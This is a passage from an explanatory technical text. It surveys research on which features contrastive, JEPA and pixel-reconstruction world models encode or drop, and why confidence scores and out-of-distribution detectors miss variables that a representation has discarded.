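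*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three sizes of the language model Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), all trained on the same example conversations. These contained accidental correlations. For instance, requests with the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to have answers without the usual introductory sentence, and mathematics questions with a character's backstory tended to have solutions in a particular format. All three models learned such correlations. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

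## How world models settle what to encode

A classifier trains on labels, so a feature can lower its loss only by helping to predict them. World models mostly train on recordings without labels, such as video from a robot's camera and a record of the robot's actions. Their developers therefore have to choose a different objective, the quantity that training minimises, and this choice largely determines which parts of the scene the model encodes.

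Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges the main objectives along a spectrum. At one end, a model has to reproduce every pixel. In the middle, it predicts a learned representation of what comes next. At the other end, it keeps only what it needs to work out the value of each action, as the game-playing system MuZero does. Kim argues that no position is best in general, because a good representation keeps what its task requires and drops what interferes.

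### Reconstructing pixels and telling images apart

Pixel reconstruction gives more weight to objects that fill more pixels, which is why DreamerV3 lost the shape of a small object in front of video backgrounds. The loss sums squared errors over all pixels, and a 3 × 3 pixel ball in a 64 × 64 frame covers only 9 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.2%. Every visible object still affects the loss, so a model with enough capacity will encode the small ones too.

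Contrastive learning trains a model to tell images apart. The model receives two altered versions of a photograph, for instance two different crops, and has to match them among versions of other photographs. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [ e^(s(z,z⁺)) / (e^(s(z,z⁺)) + Σ e^(s(z,z⁻))) ],

where z and z⁺ are the representations of the two versions, each z⁻ is the representation of a different photograph, and s measures similarity. Any feature that the two versions share and that differs between photographs lowers this loss. Picking one photograph out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Once an easy feature supplies them, a harder feature can barely lower the loss any further, much as in gradient starvation.

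Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs and varied how many distinct digits the training set contained. With more distinct digits, the representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained on object labels was hardly affected, so the objects were still recognisable. The contrastive network learned less about the objects because it could meet its training objective using the digits.

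Developers can influence which features a network encodes. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, used images that varied in colour, texture and shape. When the images were easy to tell apart, the network represented colour well but texture and shape badly. When the matching task was harder, it represented texture and shape well but colour badly.

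A representation's size also affects what it encodes. Xue and colleagues (2023) prove in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that an easy but irrelevant feature can suppress the one that identifies the class when the representation has too few dimensions. In their experiments on handwritten digits with extra random bits, larger representations reduced this suppression. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports suppression in two widely used contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which captured colour and texture but did worse on shape. It also reports weaknesses on a range of attributes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

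### Predicting the next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) doesn't have to reproduce pixels. An encoder f turns the observation X at time t into a representation, and a predictor g uses it to forecast the representation of the next observation. Training minimises

L = E‖g(f(Xₜ)) − f(Xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(f(Xₜ)).

The first term is the average squared error of the forecast. The encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every observation the same representation, a failure called collapse. The regulariser R prevents collapse by penalising representations that vary too little, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One common regulariser, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary and the numbers to be uncorrelated. Another, SIGReg, pushes their joint distribution towards a Gaussian.

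This loss lets a model ignore the flutter of leaves, which would use up much of the capacity of a model that reconstructs pixels. But R only requires that the representation vary, not that it record any particular differences between observations.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, show how the loss can reach zero even when the representation contains no information about the moving objects. Suppose each video has its own background noise, which stays fixed throughout. An encoder could copy some of this noise into the representation, and the predictor could then return its input unchanged and always be right. The representation would also vary enough to satisfy R, because the noise differs between videos.

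They tested this with a million 17-frame videos of a dot that moves according to known actions. When the background changed at every frame, a linear probe could locate the dot from the JEPA's representation. When the background stayed fixed within each video, the JEPA failed, even after they tuned its settings for each type and level of noise. A single extra dot that never moved caused a similar drop. A model that reconstructed pixels worked with fixed backgrounds at noise levels up to 1.5, on their scale of brightness relative to the dot.

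Sobal and colleagues also tried inverse dynamics, which trains the representation by predicting the action taken between two frames. It worked with every background, but the representation left out other dots that the actions didn't move. They suggest that a JEPA trained on dashboard video might learn the pattern of the clouds instead of the behaviour of other drivers, although their experiments covered only the toy videos.

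### Why the slow features win

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) traced the failure to the choice of comparisons in JEPAs that use a contrastive loss. These models normally compare a forecast with frames from other videos, which are easy to tell apart by their backgrounds. When Gulati and Nemenman took the comparison frames from the same video instead, the background was the same in all of them and no longer helped. The error in locating the dot fell to about that of a network trained directly on the dot's position.

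The same change worked on recordings of a real pendulum with artificial noise. The representation had only two numbers, so each one could be plotted as a point. Without noise, the points formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into a separate cluster for each recording, and the new comparisons restored it. With the original objective, more or longer recordings did not solve the problem.

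The remedy works only if each recording covers a wide range of the system's behaviour, and noise that changes over about the length of a recording still causes trouble. Comparisons within a recording also don't reward the encoder for capturing useful variables that stay constant throughout it. If the pendulum's length differed between recordings, for example, training would do little to make the encoder keep it, even though length affects how fast a pendulum swings.

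*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the slow-feature bias in simple video games. Its version of Pong has a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. The table shows a probe's error in recovering each of these from the representation, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
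| LeWorldModel (a JEPA), default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The untrained network's random weights kept a fair amount of information about the ball, and training removed it. Lack of space can't be the whole reason, because the representation has 192 numbers and the game has only six state variables, not counting velocities. In Dino, a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose to 1.0, and this wasn't visible in the training loss.

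Tuning recovered much of the missing information in Pong but not in the other two games. In Dino, the tuned LeWorldModel still had an error of 0.990 for the cactus, and in Golf its errors for the two kinds of moving obstacle were about 1. MotionJEPA adds the task of predicting a representation of the *difference* between two consecutive frames from the representations of those frames. With the same settings in all three games, its error was below 0.1 for every feature. Karmann and colleagues designed both the games and the method, so the comparison needs repeating elsewhere. However, MotionJEPA also improved planning in four environments that LeWorldModel's developers had used.

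Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time between forecasts. If a yes/no variable has a 1% chance of flipping each frame, its current value provides 0.92 bits of information about its value in the next frame, but only 0.23 bits about its value 30 frames later. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses this by stacking JEPAs so that each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position and gradually lost the pose of its legs. This sorting was weak in environments where the fastest variable changed less than twice as quickly as the slowest.

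According to *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), JEPA world models that predict the representation of a single next frame can miss velocity for a different reason. One frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, just as the position of the weight on a spring didn't show its velocity. Models in the Dreamer family carry a running state from frame to frame, so they can accumulate this information.

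### A cue that matters but cannot be predicted

In the examples with fixed backgrounds, the representation kept useless information. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) examines whether a JEPA would drop essential information because it is unpredictable.

The main experiment uses images of 12 × 12 pixels. At each step, a 3 × 3 patch in one corner takes one of two values at random, with equal odds. The rest of the image is a wave pattern that moves in a completely predictable way. An agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch, so the patch is the only thing it needs to see.

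Pendharkar also varied whether the agent's actions control the patch and whether the patch affects the reward, then trained the same encoder under several objectives. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recovered the patch's value. Chance is 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, affects reward | Controllable, no effect | Uncontrollable, no effect | Uncontrollable, affects reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
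| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| JEPA, predictor also receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with an added controllability objective | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The main result, in the last column, is that the JEPA's representation held essentially no information about a visible patch that determined the reward. Reward labels raised the probe's accuracy from 0.51 to 1.00. The JEPA's representation still varied in about 40 directions, so it hadn't collapsed. Pixel reconstruction also kept the patch, but it kept the irrelevant ones too. In a second environment, accuracy was again 0.51 for the JEPA and 1.00 with reward labels.

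A larger representation made almost no difference. When Pendharkar increased it from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. A small number of reward labels helped much more:

| Share of transitions with a reward label | Accuracy for the patch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 1.00 |

Pendharkar counts a feature as retained when probe accuracy reaches 0.75. By that standard, 2% of the 20,000 training transitions, or about 400, is enough, because accuracy was 0.77 at that level. But a probe with that accuracy is still wrong almost a quarter of the time, and full recovery took 5%.

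To check that unpredictability was the cause, Pendharkar varied how often the patch repeated its previous value while keeping its effect on the reward the same. In a third environment, the JEPA's accuracy was 1.00 when the patch always repeated and 0.61 when it was random. But the table suggests that predictability isn't always enough for the JEPA to encode the patch. An action determines how a controllable patch will change, so a predictor that receives the action could forecast the patch perfectly, yet the JEPA still scored 0.51 in that case. A likely reason is that the background is perfectly predictable too, so the objective doesn't favor encoding the patch over the background.

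Inverse dynamics had the same weakness. With random actions, it reached 0.52 for the uncontrollable patch that affects reward. It reached 1.00 when most of the recorded actions came from an agent that already responded to the patch, because those actions revealed the patch's value. Pendharkar regards this as a form of supervision.

These experiments use only small, artificial images. Pendharkar states that the results don't show a failure in any large pretrained model or indicate how often important cues are unpredictable in natural data.

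### Keeping what affects reward

Bisimulation offers a precise way to say which states a representation should separate. It defines the distance between two states i and j roughly as

d(i,j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γD(i,j),

where r is the reward, D is the distance between the distributions of next states (itself measured with d), and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two states are at distance zero if they lead to the same rewards now and later, however different they look.

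In Pendharkar's main experiment, two states that differ only in the patch have rewards that differ by 1. The next patch is random in both cases, so D is zero and the bisimulation distance between the states is 1. A representation based on bisimulation would therefore keep the patch. If the patch had no effect on reward, the distance would be zero and the representation could drop it. In a single training run, Pendharkar found that the patch's two values were 0.105 apart in the JEPA's representation and about 2.0 apart in the one trained by pixel reconstruction.

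Kim states the general proposition that a representation can be sufficient for predicting future observations but not for choosing actions. Reward labels address this, but they tie the representation to one reward. The reward-trained model in the table ignored the patches that didn't affect reward, which was right for its task but would be wrong if a later task depended on them. Kinney and Watson's pragmatic method had the same drawback when the available choices changed.

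### Selecting sets of features

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that a JEPA doesn't necessarily drop a feature because it is unpredictable. A traffic light is unpredictable to a driver who approaches it for the first time, but a JEPA may still encode it because it helps to predict what the traffic will do.

They let S stand for a set of features and Yₜ(S) for the values of those features at time t. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent it and its values have exactly the entropy (the amount of information) that the regulariser demands. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects

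S* = the feasible set S with the largest I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)).

The quantity on the right is the predictive information, the number of bits that the set's present values give about its next values. In the proof, the regulariser fixes the total entropy of the representation. The prediction error can then fall only if the current representation leaves less uncertainty about the next one, which raises the mutual information between them.

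Since the total entropy is fixed, maximising predictive information is the same as minimising

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S)).

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains when the whole current observation X is known. The second, predictive leakage, is the information about those next values that the observation contains but the set does not.

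The leakage is a conditional mutual information, like the added loss from ignoring a variable in the cow and camel example. A classifier can't change its labels, so its loss rises whenever it drops a useful feature, but a JEPA learns its own target, so it can drop the traffic light without any leakage if it also drops the traffic.

### The light and the cyclist

Suppose a light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist stops or rides one step later according to its colour. The light's current colour doesn't predict its next colour. The cyclist's current behaviour reflects the light's previous colour, so it doesn't predict what the cyclist will do next. Each feature alone therefore has 0 bits of predictive information, but together they have 1 bit, because the light's current colour determines the cyclist's next move.

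Now suppose there are also two independent yes/no features, each of which repeats its previous value with probability 0.85, and the representation has room for two bits. The table compares the possible choices of two whole features. In the last row, the repeating features are more stable.

| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
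| Cyclist and one repeating feature (0.85) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Light and one repeating feature (0.85) | 1.61 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Both repeating features (0.85) | 1.22 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Both repeating features (0.90) | 0.94 | 0 | 1.06 |

At a repeat probability of 0.85, the JEPA encodes the light and the cyclist, which have 1 bit, over the repeating features, which have 0.78 bits in total. At 0.9, the repeating features have 1.06 bits in total, so the JEPA encodes those instead. The switch happens at about 0.89. The light, the cyclist and the link between them are the same in both cases. The JEPA drops the light and the cyclist because the repeating features have become easier to predict.

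Ranking features individually would give a different answer over most of this range. The light and the cyclist each score zero, so they would rank below even two features that repeat with probability 0.6 and together provide only 0.06 bits.

### Testing the prediction

Levy and colleagues tested their account on sequences of collages made from small photographs. They limited the representation to three numbers so that the features had to compete for space. They trained each configuration three times unless otherwise noted.

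The first experiment put two photographs beside a random two-colour light. At every step, one photograph changed and the other stayed. With probability q the light determined which one would change, and otherwise the choice was random. The light therefore always takes up one bit but becomes more useful as q rises. If the representation fully identifies both photographs, the light adds the following amounts of information about the next step:

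| q | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information added by the light (bits) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1 |

As q increased, a probe recovered the light's colour more accurately, even though the light's next colour remained completely random. Ranking features by how well each predicts itself can't explain this. To check that the model had learned the dynamics, Levy and colleagues gave it the real next collage and one that couldn't follow from the current collage. At q = 1, the model's forecast was closer to the real one 77% of the time, against 50% by chance.

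In the second experiment, four photographs formed two pairs, A/B and C/D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied into the other position at the next step. The experimenters raised the chance that C would be copied to D from 0.60 to 1, which raised the average copying probability for C/D from 0.75 to 0.95. The average for A/B stayed at 0.80. The representation favoured A/B when the C/D average was 0.75 and C/D when it was 0.95. A and B therefore became harder to recover, although nothing about them had changed.

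The third experiment kept the A/B pair and enlarged the competing group from 2 photographs to 4, 8 and 16. The average copying probability stayed at 0.85 for the pair and 0.93 for the larger group. The photographs in the group became harder to recover each time it grew, and with 16 of them the representation switched to favouring A/B in all three runs. With a weaker regulariser, this switch occurred in only one of three runs. The photographs also changed in size and layout as the group grew, so some of the effect may come from the difficulty of extracting them.

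Because of these relationships, training a model to encode one variable can change how well it encodes others. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing C, the representation of D also improved, and A and B became harder to recover. At the largest weight on this loss, a probe recovered D almost as well as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. They trained each of these configurations only once.

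They also supplied C directly to the predictor. Doing so strengthened D when C was copied to D at least 75% of the time. It also usually weakened B but strengthened A, which the theory doesn't explain because it assigns a value to A and B only as a pair. Anyone who steers a model this way therefore has to check all the features that matter, not just the intended one.

### Where the two accounts agree

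If features evolve independently, the present value of one provides no information about the next value of another, so the predictive information of a set is the sum of the predictive information of its features. If every feature also takes up the same space, the best set contains the features that best predict their own next values. Earlier work ranks features by this measure.

Both accounts therefore explain Pendharkar's result. The patch predicts neither its own next value nor anything else in the image, so it has no predictive information alone or in a set. The accounts would differ if the patch had visible consequences. If a door in the image opened one step after the patch was lit, for example, the patch could be encoded because it helps predict the door. The reward in Pendharkar's experiment isn't part of the image, so predicting the image doesn't require the JEPA to learn how the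 patch affects the reward.

Whether a JEPA drops an important variable depends on whether the variable is predictable, whether it affects something else the model keeps, and what else competes for space in the representation. A JEPA is more likely to drop a warning light that had no visible effect during the recordings than a traffic light on a busy road.

The theorem assumes that every encoder matches the regulariser's target distribution exactly, and that forecast errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction. Without the second assumption, training maximises only a lower bound on the predictive information. The experiments support the direction of the effects in very small models, but they do not establish how large the effects are in large models trained on natural video.

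A predictor may ignore a variable even when the representation encodes it. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) added up to 30 moving distractors to a small grid world. The model's forecasts became almost identical for different actions, although a probe could still recover the actions' effects from the representation.

### When LeJEPA recovers every variable

LeJEPA is a simplified JEPA without a predictor. It makes the representations of successive observations as similar as possible, while SIGReg keeps their overall distribution Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible representation contains all the variables that generated the observations, up to a rotation or reflection.

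Its assumptions rule out most of the competition described above. The variables must be independent and evolve independently, which excludes the light and the cyclist. Their distribution must stay the same over time, and each change must consist of a predictable part plus independent noise. The variables must also be Gaussian and all have the same correlation ρ between one step and the next. The representation must have exactly as many numbers as there are variables, and training must reach the optimum.

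The proof compares a variable with distorted versions of itself. If a variable has correlation ρ between steps, a purely quadratic pattern in it has correlation ρ², a cubic one ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any distortion makes successive representations less similar, so the best representation is linear. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds that meet the other general conditions, only Gaussian variables guarantee this linear recovery.

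The same calculation shows why the shared ρ matters. Suppose one variable has ρ = 0.99 and another has ρ = 0.9. A quadratic pattern in the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98, higher than the fast variable's 0.9. If the regulariser only requires uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, as VICReg does, a two-number representation scores better by storing the slow variable twice, once directly and once as this pattern, than by storing both variables. The first nine such patterns, starting with the quadratic one, all have higher correlations than the fast variable. An exactly Gaussian distribution would rule out this pair, but in practice SIGReg enforces that only approximately. Something similar may explain how the Pong model could fill 192 numbers and still fail to encode the ball.

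In simulations that met the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999. For images of a robot arm with two joints, R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed a Gaussian random process. On recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy, R² never exceeded 0.50. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, including the shared ρ, so we can't tell from the drop which assumption matters most.

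Klindt and colleagues also tested LeJEPA with representations that were too small, using fewer than eight numbers for eight true variables. It recovered about as many variables as it had numbers and represented the rest poorly, rather than compressing all eight a little. The theory doesn't yet predict which variables LeJEPA will keep.

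## Why the predictor stays confident, and what happens when it is acted on

If a predictor's representation has lost a variable completely, a change in that variable can't affect the predictor's confidence or the measured distance between a new input and the training data. So a developer who can't tell in advance which variables the predictor has dropped can't rely on low confidence or a large distance to show when one of them starts to matter.

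### Identical representations give identical scores

Let f be the encoder, which turns an input x into a representation f(x). Any score computed from the representation alone has the form h(f(x)). If two inputs x and x′ differ only in a variable that the encoder drops, then

f(x) = f(x′), and therefore h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)).

This is true for every function h, so designing a better h cannot avoid it. Examples of h include the probability of the predicted label, the distance to the nearest training example, and any estimate of how common such representations were in training.

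The predictor that uses only the background therefore gives "camel" a probability of 95% whether the animal on the sand is a camel or a cow.

How widely the argument applies depends on where the variable was lost. The table shows which scores can change when only that variable changes.

| Where the variable dropped out | Confidence in the output | Distance between representations | Score computed from the raw input |
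|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved: missing from the input | No | No | No |
| Unencoded: in the input but not in the representation | No | No | Yes |
| Unused: in the representation, but the output does not depend on it | No | Yes | Yes |

Even when the score can respond to a variable, the response may be too small to notice, because encoders often shrink a variable's influence without removing it. If changing the variable moves the representation by at most δ, and the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the score changes by at most Kδ. When δ is small, this change is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation among familiar inputs.

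### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that very different images can produce identical classifier outputs. The paper's ImageNet classifier can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of new numbers, uses 1,000 of the new numbers as scores for the 1,000 classes, and ignores the rest when it classifies. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18.

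Researchers took the class scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. By searching, they also found images whose scores in an ordinary network, a ResNet-152, nearly matched those of another image. All these images were constructed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a camera would produce one.

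Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the standard classification loss. If s stands for the class scores and n for the ignored numbers, the information that an image x contains about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y;x) = I(y;s) + I(y;n|s).

Training increases the first part. Once the class scores determine the label, the second part is zero, even if the ignored numbers also contain everything needed to identify the object. The loss then does not train the network to use them.

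Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make this impossible. All the information about the label then has to go into the class scores. They prove that it stays there after a distribution shift if the shift does not make the ignored numbers more informative about the label, and if knowing the ignored numbers does not make the class scores more informative. The second condition rules out cases like exclusive-or.

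### Should an unusual value raise an alarm?

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the right response is unclear. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂.

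Suppose the classifier now receives the input (1, 1000). The second value is a thousand standard deviations from anything in training, but the classifier is exactly as confident as it would be for (1, 0). A doctor would want an alarm if x₂ were a medical measurement, but the classifier would be right to ignore x₂ if it were the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so a developer has to use other knowledge to decide which response is correct, as with the list of changes that should make no difference.

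### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, for example a class of object absent from training. Many detection methods start with an ordinary classifier and flag inputs on which it has low confidence or whose representations are far from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither property is the same as coming from a different source.

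A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on new images of those classes. It was then given images of dogs, and the distance of each image's representation from the training classes was measured. A randomly chosen dog image was farther away than a randomly chosen image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The dogs' representations almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs.

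Confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is familiar, because a familiar image can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can clearly resemble a known class. Many studies set a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A random score would miss 95%. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores missed over 60% on average. A language model that judged the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy did no better than chance on sentence pairs from another dataset.

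A detector can also fail even when the representation contains the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector can't do because it doesn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Much of the performance gap between this classifier and the distance-based detector came from irrelevant directions in the representation. When they used the unfamiliar images to select the directions, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

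Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the network's representation responds. In 19 test settings, a classifier trained with labels could use these responses to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such labels matched the classifier, although some came fairly close. In one setting, a distance-based detector reached 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the classifier.

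The same study shows that a low score can come from a faulty test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs doesn't have this problem, because their network never trained on dogs.

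Ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a ResNet-50 using 21 detection methods. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a small example of two networks with the same test accuracy, although one merges inputs that the other keeps apart.

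### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

An ensemble combines several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps if the networks learn different features, but if all of them ignore the animal's shape, they will agree about a cow on sand. Ensembles of the networks that classified composite images had the same weakness because they all still relied on the simpler half.

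Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between models measures the wrong thing even in principle. It reflects uncertainty about which model fits the data, and that uncertainty would disappear with unlimited training data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Their experiment approximated the uncertainty in a network's last layer statistically and did not use an ensemble. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single model.

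Another approach trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the original classes, where the network should have stayed confident.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly placed bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to place hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines. This approach works when the developer can collect representative examples of the inputs that will cause errors, but a driverless car will meet kinds of object that nobody collected examples of.

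Performance improves with model size, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels on a broad collection of images. On a difficult set of new classes, even the linear classifier with access to the unfamiliar images had an error rate above 5% using DINOv2's representation. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from the same representation.

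### Training on a single kind of image

A radiology model trained only on X-rays may not need to encode that an image is an X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a theorem. It divides the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which identify the kind of image. All the training images are of the same kind, so the domain features provide no information about the label. A representation that keeps all the information about the label and as little else as possible must therefore drop them.

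The models trained on medical images failed to flag 53% of handwritten digits as a different kind of image, although no person would confuse the two. The miss rate would have been 95% if the scores had been unrelated to the kind of image, so the models had kept some of the information that separates them. The theorem assumes perfect compression, which real training only approximates.

In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the same team (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measured how close real networks come to this. They trained networks on eight datasets that each contained one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. The representation had 2,048 numbers, but on six of the datasets it varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. On the other two, rocks and household waste, it varied in many more directions because images of the same class differed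 a lot.

They also prove an approximate version of the argument from identical representations. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ by ε in the main directions, and have an average squared length of at most τ² in all the others. Then the average gap between their nearest-neighbour scores is at most about

ε + 4τ².

If both quantities are small, the scores are nearly the same. A similar bound applies to confidence. In nearly all the tests, unfamiliar inputs had more length in the suppressed directions than familiar ones, so some information remained there, but standard scores gave it little weight.

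### Three ways around the argument, and their limits

**Broad pretraining.** Training on many kinds of image rewards a network for encoding what distinguishes them. With DINOv2's representation, a detector missed only 1.09% of images from other domains, but it missed 81.21% of new classes within the same domain because the representation did not separate those classes well enough. When DINOv2 was trained further on one kind of image, the collapse returned, with the representation varying in fewer directions, and the miss rate tended to rise.

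Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore uses two representations. DINOv2 first rejects images that are unlike the training images as a whole, and a network trained on the labels then looks for new classes among the rest. Without the DINOv2 filter, one such network missed 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of new classes within its own domain. The filter mainly helps with images from other domains, so the detection of new classes remains weak. Their 2026 paper instead trains the classifier to copy some of DINOv2's representation, which lowered the miss rate for other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points with three distance-based scores.

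The argument doesn't apply to a score computed directly from the pixels, because such a score doesn't use the classifier's representation. The score usually comes from a generative model that estimates p(x), how probable an input is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues object that p(x) doesn't determine whether the input came from a different distribution, because that also depends on how probable the input is under the other distribution.

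They illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left reaches 0.92, because its score increases with x. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie to the right, which a developer would not know beforehand.

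The same tension appears with images. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a model of ImageNet representations, the model became better at detecting unfamiliar images. A score on the raw input would also raise an alarm when the distant planet's temperature changed. Even a correct alarm may not indicate what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors separated several kinds of unfamiliar image from familiar ones, but gave the different kinds heavily overlapping scores.

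**Forced sensitivity.** A developer can instead penalise a network for ignoring changes in its input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a classifier that measures how close an input's representation is to the centre of each class. They add the penalty

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ K‖² − 1)²,

where Σ K is the sum of the closeness scores and ∇ₓ is their rate of change with respect to the input. The penalty grows if the scores respond too strongly to the input or too weakly. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the network became certain near the training data and uncertain elsewhere. A penalty only on responding too strongly didn't achieve this.

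Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this speculative. The penalty controls how quickly the total score changes in its steepest direction, but an image has thousands of other directions in which the score could stay constant. Methods that require every pair of distant inputs to have distant representations would prevent this. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that these methods depend on a measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for data such as images. If the measure counts changed pixels, for example, a traffic light turning red is a much smaller change than a passing cloud.

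Sensitivity can also make predictions worse. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that constraints enforcing it reduced the collapse of features and improved detection on simple tasks, but not significantly on harder ones. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input as well did not prevent the collapse. The constraints also lowered accuracy under distribution shift. For instance, a network that had to encode colour did worse on handwritten digits with new colours. A variable kept for a detector is also available to the classifier, which may use it as a shortcut.

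### When a planner acts on the forecast

So far the conditions have changed for outside reasons, such as photographs arriving from a zoo. If someone uses the forecasts to choose actions, those choices can also change the conditions, and they tend to do so in cases where the predictor overestimates how well the action will turn out.

Suppose the value of a project is ab, where a and b are the amounts of two resources. In every past project a and b were equal, so a predictor that ignores b and outputs a² was exactly right. A planner now has 10 units to divide between the two resources and picks the division with the highest predicted value.

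| a | b | Forecast (a²) | True value (ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
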